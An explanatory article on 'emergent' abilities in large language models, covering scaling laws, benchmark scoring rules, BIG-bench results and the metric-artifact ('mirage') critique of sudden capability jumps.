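# Emergent abilities in large language models and the metric-artifact critique

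## How language models are scaled and scored

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and for years the surest way to improve one was to make it bigger. On most tests, scores rise gradually with size. On some, small models fail, models ten times larger fail about as badly, and then at some size the score rises steeply. In 2022 researchers called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them and smaller models lack them. A year later a group at Stanford University argued that the steep rises come from how researchers score the tests, and that the models themselves improve gradually. This argument is called the metric-artifact critique or the mirage argument.

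The dispute matters for safety. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) warned in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that harmful abilities absent from small models may appear in large ones and be hard to anticipate. If the critique is right, developers might be able to anticipate such abilities by testing small models with finer-grained metrics.

### Next-token prediction and loss

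Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. Answering a question works the same way. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

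A model acquires these probabilities in pretraining. The developer runs it over an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the token which really did come next gets more probability. The penalty that training pushes down is the loss:

loss = −log(probability given to the correct token)

If the text in the example continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, using natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The average loss over a great many tokens is called the pretraining loss, or cross-entropy loss, and lower values are better.

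The formula can also be inverted to give probability = e^(−loss). An average loss of 2 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.14 on the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 0.15. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) based the Stanford critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, on this conversion.

### Scaling laws

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the number of computing operations (FLOP) used in training. The first two roughly determine the third. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per training token. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

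Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a strikingly simple curve. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data,

loss = (c / N)^0.076

where c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a power law: whenever N grows by a given factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed factor too. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent is smaller still, about 0.05, so ten times the compute buys a loss about 11% lower. These are modest returns, but they are very regular ones. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, they extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it.

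A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. A laboratory can therefore train a few cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this predictability is much of the reason companies were willing to pay for large models.

The law has needed repairs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

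loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable, and scaling cannot reduce it. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and by training on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model larger (5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the data). Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and supported this with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

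Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much training a model has had, which matters when someone reports that an ability appeared "at" a certain number of parameters. Nobody has derived the exponents in scaling laws from first principles in a way that would guarantee them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

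### Benchmarks, chance and prompts

People generally want a language model to do tasks such as adding, translating or writing programs, rather than just to have a low loss. They test these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and average the score across the questions. Such tests are called downstream tasks, to distinguish them from predicting ordinary text.

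A model straight out of pretraining only continues text, so the tester has to write a prompt that makes the task recognisable. The usual method in this literature is few-shot prompting, which Brown and colleagues made popular. The prompt contains solved examples, such as "48 plus 76 is 124", followed by an unsolved one, which the model completes without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples. With one example the method is called one-shot prompting, and with an instruction and no examples it is called zero-shot. On four-digit addition, the largest GPT-3 model got 4% of the answers right zero-shot, 14% one-shot and 25.5% few-shot. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

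A score also has to be compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing. Chance is 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question across 57 subjects, and 20% on the five-option word analogies of the old American SAT. When the model must write the answer, as in arithmetic, chance is close to zero. On small tests, scores from guessing can vary noticeably around the chance level. Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points on one three-way reasoning test with 1,500 questions, so a score of 34% there is no evidence that a model does better than the 33% expected from guessing.

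### Three scoring rules

Exact match gives a score of 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. For 48 plus 76, the output "124" scores 1, and both "123" and "purple" score 0.

Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns more probability to the correct option than to any other, and 0 otherwise. A model that assigns 0.28 to the right answer and 0.24 to each of three wrong ones scores 1. The tester reads these probabilities directly, without asking the model to name an option.

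The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.4 has a Brier score of (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. The metric is continuous, meaning that a small change in the probabilities produces only a small change in the score.

The difference between the rules is easiest to see on a single two-option question, as a model gradually shifts its probability towards the right answer:

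| Probability on the right option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Going from 0.30 to 0.49 earns nothing under the multiple-choice grade, and the next 0.02 earns everything. The Brier score and the loss register the whole journey. (A benchmark averages over many questions, though. Its score leaps only if many of those questions cross the line at about the same model size, which is a further fact about the models and the questions and does not follow from the rule alone.)

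### Reading a scaling curve

Researchers present most of the evidence in this dispute as scaling curves. Each point represents a separately trained model, with its scale in parameters or FLOP on the horizontal axis and its score on the task on the vertical axis.

The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the step from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion is as wide as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. This keeps the smaller models from bunching together. On a linear axis, seven of the eight GPT-3 models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, would fall in the leftmost 8% of the plot.

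A logarithmic horizontal axis can make steady growth look sudden. If a score rises in proportion to the parameter count, from 0.5% at 1 billion to 5% at 10 billion and 50% at 100 billion, it forms a straight line on ordinary axes but a curve that stays nearly flat and then rises steeply on a logarithmic horizontal axis. A bend in such a plot is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anything sudden happened. It is still useful, because developers tend to scale up by multiples, and someone whose next model will be ten times larger wants to know how much can change over a factor of ten.

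These plots can mislead in two other ways. The vertical axis is usually linear, so 0.01% and 0.5% both look like zero even though one is fifty times the other. The points can also be far apart. OpenAI's GPT-3 series has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any line joining those two points is a guess about how models between those sizes would perform.

### The puzzle

Ganguli and colleagues recount that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered less than 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly. The 13-billion model reached 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Brown and colleagues had scored the task by exact match on 2,000 random sums. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, since they searched the training data for those sums and found only 17. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, accuracy rose tenfold, while the formula of Kaplan and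 colleagues implies a fall in loss of about 18%. The loss curve is smooth and gives no indication of where accuracy would rise sharply.

As with arithmetic, scores on MMLU jumped with size. Every Gopher model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, hardly better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. On many other tasks, scores rise smoothly, as GPT-3's did on trivia questions and most of the word-unscrambling tasks. Researchers need to explain why scores on some tasks jump when the loss never does.

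A model's performance on one task can change quickly while its average performance changes slowly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. The comparison shows how a sudden jump on one task is possible, but it gives no way to predict which tasks will jump or when.

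Loss on general text may also be the wrong place to look for progress on a specific task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) instead measured the loss on the correct answers to six tasks whose scores jump as models grow. That loss was already improving among small models whose scores were still near chance. On those six tasks, at least, something relevant was getting better before the scores rose. Wei and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because it did not explain why the scores then rose so steeply or make it possible to predict the scale at which they would.

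### How the dispute unfolded

In 2020 Brown and colleagues noted a "significant jump" in arithmetic between their two largest models but did not build a theory on it. In February 2022 Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used that case and others to contrast predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. The same year, 450 researchers released BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), performance on most of the tasks improved smoothly with model size, but on some the score stayed near zero and then jumped, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour. Later in 2022 Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, gathered dozens of examples and called them "emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues responded with the metric-artifact critique in April 2023, and their paper received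 an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

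## What was reported as emergent in 2022

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that complex systems have properties nobody could work out from the behaviour of their parts. By itself, the definition requires only a difference between smaller and larger models and sets no condition on what happens at the sizes in between.

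Most of the dispute concerns two further claims that Wei and colleagues made about emergence, which Schaeffer and colleagues later labelled sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises steeply. Unpredictability means that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

The definition does not require an ability to appear suddenly or unpredictably. Suppose that models with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters score 25%, 25%, 30%, 36% and 42% on a test with four options per question. The two smallest do no better than guessing and so lack the ability, and the largest has it, but the score never jumps. Even a sudden change can be predictable. A child may become able to reach a light switch within weeks, but a parent who tracked the child's height could have guessed roughly when. The parent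 could not have guessed it from a record of failed attempts, and test scores stuck at chance are that kind of record. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities "by simply extrapolating" the performance of smaller models. That is correct, but some other measurement of the same models might do better.

In practice, Wei and colleagues classed a task as emergent if performance stayed near chance up to a certain scale and was well above chance beyond it. This test requires some sharpness, but it doesn't limit the range of scales over which performance may rise, and whoever reads the curve must judge what counts as near chance.

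### The scaling curves

Wei and colleagues collected results from earlier papers. The main ones come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For each ability they listed the scale at which it first appeared. Some of their entries are:

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
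| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Arithmetic is the best-known case. On a task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improve at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). LaMDA models show the same pattern, but their scores rise at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). A LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters used almost exactly as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and still scored near zero. The threshold therefore depends at least as much on the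 model family, with its own data and design, as on the task.

The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on how much success counts as having it. Wei and colleagues report that three-digit arithmetic emerges in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, although most of the rise in three-digit addition scores came between that model and the 175-billion-parameter one.

On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better. Both Gopher and the much smaller Chinchilla reached this level, so training compute tracks the improvement better than model size does. Between the second-largest and the largest models, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

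However, the MMLU curves are weak evidence for sharpness because they have large gaps between model sizes. Gopher has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a gap of about 43 times in compute, and Chinchilla has a compute gap of about 66 times. Gradual improvement across either gap would produce the same two points on the graph as a sudden jump within it.

TruthfulQA tests whether models answer questions truthfully. Its designers selected the questions adversarially against GPT-3, so it is not very surprising that GPT-3 models of every size failed to beat chance. Small Gopher models also failed, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20% above chance. Yet Wei and colleagues classified BIG-bench's version of TruthfulQA as a task on which scores do not correlate with scale.

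Word in Context is the most instructive example because researchers had already published a possible explanation for why models failed at it. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a one-shot prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. A few-shot prompt raised its accuracy to about 55% on the development questions, but not on the test set. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was either GPT-3's architecture, which processes text in only one direction, or its training objective of predicting the next token. They suggested training a bidirectional model of similar size. Chinchilla, which was trained with somewhat more compute than GPT-3, also failed.

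Google then trained PaLM, which reads in one direction and predicts the next token, as GPT-3 does. Its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance. The score jumped between the 62-billion and 540-billion models, and the comparison is fairly clean because both trained on 780 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues' diagnosis was reasonable, but the remedy turned out to be unnecessary. Anyone who explains today why models of the current size cannot do something is in a similar position, although this example doesn't show which failures more scale will fix.

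### Methods that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it has no effect on performance, or lowers it, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, began to outperform ordinary prompting on math word problems only at about 10²³ FLOP.

Another example is instruction finetuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, to help it follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues cite, this lowered performance in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised it only at roughly 100 billion. In a third technique, a model proposes an answer and then judges it true or false. Researchers at Anthropic found that this estimated whether the model's answers were right better than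 the standard method did, but only in their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

The scale at which these abilities appear varies widely. Finetuning a model to write its working on a "scratchpad" begins to help with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters, with some 28,000 times less compute than PaLM needed for Word in Context. The reported threshold for instruction following also fell within months. Another group got instruction finetuning to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and human raters preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on human feedback, to much larger models. Wei and colleagues state that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

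### BIG-bench and its breakthroughs

Most of the examples came from BIG-bench, whose 200-odd tasks include Swahili proverbs, chess problems and films described in emoji. The model families tested on it include GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) notes that Google's internal dense and sparse models were also tested (a sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token). Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of families at about ten.

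Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of the tasks by hand. Any fixed rule for "near chance", they reasoned, would only have hidden their judgement inside the rule. Counting through their published lists gives:

| Pattern of scores | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rise smoothly with scale | 58 | General knowledge, unit conversion |
| Leave chance level with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Modified arithmetic, word unscrambling |
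| Leave chance level only with PaLM | 42 | Proverbs, logic grid puzzles |
| Stay at chance for every model | 45 | Sudoku, checkmate in one move |
| Other | 40 | Too noisy, unrelated to scale, or worse with scale |

About a third of the tasks (67) therefore counted as emergent. The evidence is weaker for the 42 that emerged only in PaLM. On 14 of these, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM was the smallest of the three and was trained with the least compute. Size cannot explain this difference, and Wei and colleagues point instead to PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages, and to details such as how it splits numbers into digits. Some of the tests are also very small. The logical arguments task has only 32 questions, so one lucky answer raises the score by about three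 percentage points.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists identifying figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and modified arithmetic among BIG-bench's highest-ranking "breakthrough" tasks. These tasks call for quite different skills, namely a feel for language, recall and calculation. The BIG-bench researchers observed that breakthrough tasks often involve several steps or components, or a brittle scoring rule, whereas tasks that improve gradually tend to draw on knowledge and memorisation. Whether scoring explains the leaps on these three tasks is disputed. The BIG-bench researchers reported that such leaps disappeared under smoother measures that give partial credit. Like Wei and colleagues, they also found that the probability of the right answer improves more smoothly than the headline score. But when Wei and colleagues rescored three emergent tasks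 that require a written answer, using every measure BIG-bench provides for them, the jump remained each time. The survey also lists arithmetic and the chemical elements among the tasks that still jump when a model can earn partial credit.

Wei and colleagues compared the keywords that contributors had attached to each task and found no pattern in subject matter. Analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the largest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively small shares, which surprised them because some of the first examples of emergence were in arithmetic. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out either. Most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, so relabeling a few tasks could easily change the ranking.

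Papers do not always agree on which tasks are emergent. Identifying chemical elements is one of BIG-bench's leading breakthrough tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce its curve as a typical published case of emergence, but Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks that improve smoothly.

### The emergence score

To find breakthroughs without inspecting every curve, the BIG-bench researchers defined two numbers. Arrange the models from smallest to largest, and call the change in score from one model to the next a step. Then

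emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(mean of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring model, and negative otherwise. BIG-bench's name for the first quantity is breakthroughness.

The two formulas differ only in that the emergence score uses a median and linearity uses a mean. A single huge step hardly affects the median, so an otherwise flat series with one such step has a tiny denominator and a large emergence score. The same step raises the mean and lowers linearity. When all the steps are equal, both scores equal the number of steps, which is the maximum for linearity.

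*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* works through a case with four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points. The steps are 5, 10 and 70, their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900, and the median of the squares is 100, whose root is 10. The emergence score is 85 / 10, or 8.5. (The mean of the squares is 1,675, which gives a linearity of 2.1 out of a possible 3.)

The survey uses this case against Schaeffer and colleagues. By the survey's account, their 2023 analysis of BIG-bench treated a result as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, though the text of their paper gives the formula for the score but no threshold. A jump from 20% to 90% would then not count as emergent. The survey suggests that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify too, but its own example scores below 20.

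The complaint is right about sharpness, because a gain of 70 points in one step is sharp by any ordinary standard. It is less convincing about the definition, because scores were already doubling at each step across the three smaller models, so the ability was not really absent before the jump. For a rise of 85 points to score 100 under the formula, the median step could be at most 0.85 points. The formula gives higher scores when a long flat stretch comes before the jump, which is close to the pattern Wei and colleagues described.

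Unfortunately the formula is also erratic, as a few invented series show:

| Scores from smallest to largest model (%) | Emergence score | Linearity (maximum possible) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 3 | 3 (3) |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 8.5 | 2.1 (3) |
| 10, 10.01, 10.02, 12 | 200 | 1.7 (3) |
| 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5, 10, 20, 90 | 854 | 3.2 (7) |

A two-point gain, too small to call a breakthrough, scores 200 because the earlier steps were tiny. The last row adds four weaker models to the start of the survey's example, which makes the score a hundred times higher even though the leap is the same. Eleven models that improve in perfectly even steps would score 10, more than the survey's example. The formula also depends only on the order of the models by size, not on how far apart they are, so a leap across a 40-fold gap in compute counts the same as a leap across a twofold gap.

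A few results in BIG-bench will also look like breakthroughs by chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, though they put the total nearer a million. They acknowledge that a high score only suggests emergence, so they also used labels that Wei had assigned by hand. Those labels are subjective, but they at least reflect the shape of the curve.

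### What became of the tasks

The 2022 collection is out of date as a list of things that language models find hard. That year, researchers made a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, from 23 of the most difficult BIG-bench tasks. They kept only tasks that use multiple choice or exact match and on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. Nine of the 23 appear on Wei and colleagues' lists of emergent tasks. Another six, including multistep arithmetic, tracking shuffled objects and a puzzle about who is lying, are on the list of tasks where no model had beaten chance.

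According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), the best models were scoring above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole by early 2025, and developers had stopped including it in their reports. Wei and colleagues had called the tasks that no model could yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", and for these six the guess was a good one. These results don't show whether the scores rose suddenly or gradually with scale, because the later models also differ from the earlier ones in data, training methods and prompting.

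The survey describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of openly available models, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, on twelve benchmarks that include MMLU, TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench Hard. None of the twelve shows the sharp transition seen in the 2022 plots. The trends are continuous, though often wavy, and on some tests performance declines among the largest models. The larger number of models fills the gaps in the earlier MMLU evidence. But averaging over thousands of models with different data and training can hide a jump that each family would show by itself, so the result is stronger evidence against a universal threshold size than against jumps within a family.

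Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard as the replacement. For each of the 23 old tasks, they wrote or borrowed a harder one that requires similar skills, and they kept revising it until two reference models both scored below 70%. The new inputs are about six times as long as the old ones, but adding length was sometimes not enough. The old task on true-or-false expressions stayed easy however long the expressions grew, because a reference model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. Kazemi and colleagues blocked this by replacing some "True" entries with true sentences, such as one about Ottawa being the capital of Canada.

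In February 2025 the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on the new benchmark, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means over the tasks, a kind of average that a few very low scores can sharply lower. The ordinary averages were 23.9% and 54.2%. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, beats every general-purpose model on the ordinary average but scores below two of them on the harmonic mean, because it fails almost completely at a handful of tasks.

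Some of the contrasts between models are as stark as any from 2022. GPT-4o scored 0% on a scheduling task and 6.5% on counting objects in a long list, while o3-mini scored 68.5% and 90%. The gains were largest in counting, planning and arithmetic, and smallest in humour, sarcasm and judgements about causes. The obvious difference between the two models is that o3-mini was trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so outsiders cannot place them on a scaling curve.

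Several generations of models have come out since those tests, so the 2025 scores don't show how well the best current models can do. Researchers still use the benchmark as a hard test. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that many smaller models remain near chance on it, and that a model with about 7 billion parameters scored 14.29% after special training in reasoning. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) still describes the scores of even the strongest reasoning models as modest.

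## How a scoring rule can turn gradual progress into a jump

Exact match gives credit only when every token of an answer is right, so a model can improve at each token for a long time before it gets many whole answers right. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows gradually, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this effect.

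### From loss to exact match

Suppose that within one family of models, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

loss = (c / N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument does not depend on this particular formula. The probability on the right token is then

p = e^(−loss)

which climbs gradually towards 1 as N grows.

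Now take answers that are L tokens long and score them by exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others, the probability of getting all of them right is

exact match ≈ p^L

This is also the probability that L biased coins all land heads.

Token edit distance is a more forgiving measure. It counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, the expected count is

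token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

(The appendix to the paper has L × (1 − ε) instead, with ε as the probability of an error. That appears to be a slip, because a model with a 1% error rate would then get 19.8 tokens out of 20 wrong.)

The two measures diverge as p improves:

| p | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 10 |
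| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

On 20-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 removes an average of four errors per answer, but exact match still rounds to zero. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 removes less than one error per answer on average, yet exact match rises by 46 percentage points. Someone who looked only at exact match would miss the larger reduction in errors.

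Edit distance also behaves oddly in arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is one edit from the target but wrong by 7,000. The derivation depends only on the fact that the same outputs can produce two very different curves, not on which measure better captures the ability to add.

### Multiple choice

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, the jump comes from a cut-off instead of from multiplying token probabilities. The model scores 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four options and the model splits the remaining probability equally among the three wrong ones. If it gives the right option 0.24, each wrong option gets about 0.253 and the grade is 0. At 0.26, each wrong option gets about 0.247 and the grade is 1. The Brier score, which here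 is the sum of the squared errors on all four options, only falls from 0.77 to 0.73.

The more similar the probabilities a model assigns to the right option on different questions, the sharper this step is in the benchmark's average score. Suppose that each question has two options, and that these probabilities are normally distributed across questions, with a mean that rises from 0.45 to 0.55. If their standard deviation is 0.02, the benchmark score rises from 0.6% to 99.4%. If it is 0.2, the score rises only from 40% to 60%.

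The tightly bunched case doesn't look much like the published curves, because it starts far below the 50% that guessing would give. Small models usually score near chance, so they already favour the right option on a fair share of the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the grade as a step function, but the published curve they set beside it lies roughly between 0.3 and 0.7. The derivation is therefore less convincing for multiple choice than for exact match, and the argument about multiple choice depends more on the results of rescoring real models.

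### Tests too small to show early progress

The exact-match scores in the upper rows of the table are small but not zero, though most tests would record them as zero. A test's resolution is the smallest difference in scores it can detect, which is one percentage point for a test with 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 0.0008, the probability that it fails all 100 questions is 0.9992^100, or about 92%. A test would need about 3,700 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one correct answer.

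The same 100 answers provide plenty of data on single tokens. At 20 tokens each, they contain 2,000 tokens, and a model with p = 0.7 gets about 1,400 of them right. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a small test is a bigger problem for exact match than for edit distance, because exact match requires the tester to tell very small accuracies apart.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, raised the resolution of their measurements without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, makes a model answer the same question repeatedly until an answer passes, up to about 100,000 times. One success in K attempts gives an estimated success rate of 1/K. They detected success rates of around 10⁻⁵ in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size. The method does not suit multiple choice, where blind guessing will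 pass within a few attempts.

Luck can also produce a success rate above zero when the model has to write its own answer. Five random digits match a five-digit target once in 100,000 attempts on average. In one of their tests, Hu and colleagues left out film titles that were common words because a model could produce them by chance. The important questions are therefore whether a small model does better than chance and whether larger models do better still.

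### Gaps between models and the logarithmic axis

Widely spaced model sizes can make a rise look steeper than it is. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If the loss on the answers followed a power law between these two points, accuracy would have climbed steadily, to about 25%, 49% and 69% for models with 25, 50 and 100 billion parameters. But a sudden leap at 90 billion would fit the two published points equally well.

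Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that the improvement would probably look smooth if enough models of intermediate size were tested. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to score 50% and one with 1,000,001 to score 90%. He replies that the score is still flat below some size and rises above it, and that extrapolating from the flat part would not have predicted the rise. This is a fair defence of the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but Wei concedes much of the claim that they appear sharply.

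Other critics attributed the apparent jump to the logarithmic horizontal axis. Wei replotted the GPT-3 arithmetic results on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, though the plot was harder to read. He also defended the logarithmic axis by noting that the sizes of models such as PaLM increase about eightfold at each step, from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters.

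Wei adds that the curve keeps its shape when the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis. But this plot can hide progress among weak models. Error rates of 99.99% and 99% look almost identical on it, even though the second model is right a hundred times as often. A logarithmic plot of accuracy would separate them. Wei objects that accuracy is often zero, which has no logarithm, but some of those zeros occur only because the tests were small. With a large enough test, the 20-token scores in the table would rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ on a logarithmic plot, and most of the visible progress would come from the weaker models.

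### The argument in full

The critique can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. On the task itself, the probability of each correct token or option rises gradually with model size.
2. An exact-match score is roughly the product of the token probabilities, and a multiple-choice grade applies a cut-off to the option probabilities.
3. Under these rules, a score can stay near its floor while the probabilities improve and then rise steeply. Small tests and widely spaced models make the rise look more abrupt.
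4. If something changes gradually, researchers can predict it from smaller models.

Conclusion: a jump in a score is not evidence that the models changed suddenly, and researchers with better measurements could have seen it coming.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that they do not claim language models "cannot display emergent abilities", only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. The derivation shows that gradual progress could produce a jump, but whether it did so on a given task depends on whether the premises hold there.

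### Are token errors independent?

Token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In their appendix, they also call a constant error rate per token "empirically false". Their explanation can still hold, because token probabilities multiply under exact match even when errors are not independent. Hu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Even if each of these conditional probabilities rises gradually, their product can stay near zero for a long time and then climb.

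This formula applies only to a model that samples its answers at random. If the model always picks its most probable token, each token is either right or wrong on a given question, depending on whether the correct token is more probable than every other. The formula also requires a single correct sequence of tokens, but a question may have several acceptable answers, or one answer that the model can divide into tokens in several ways.

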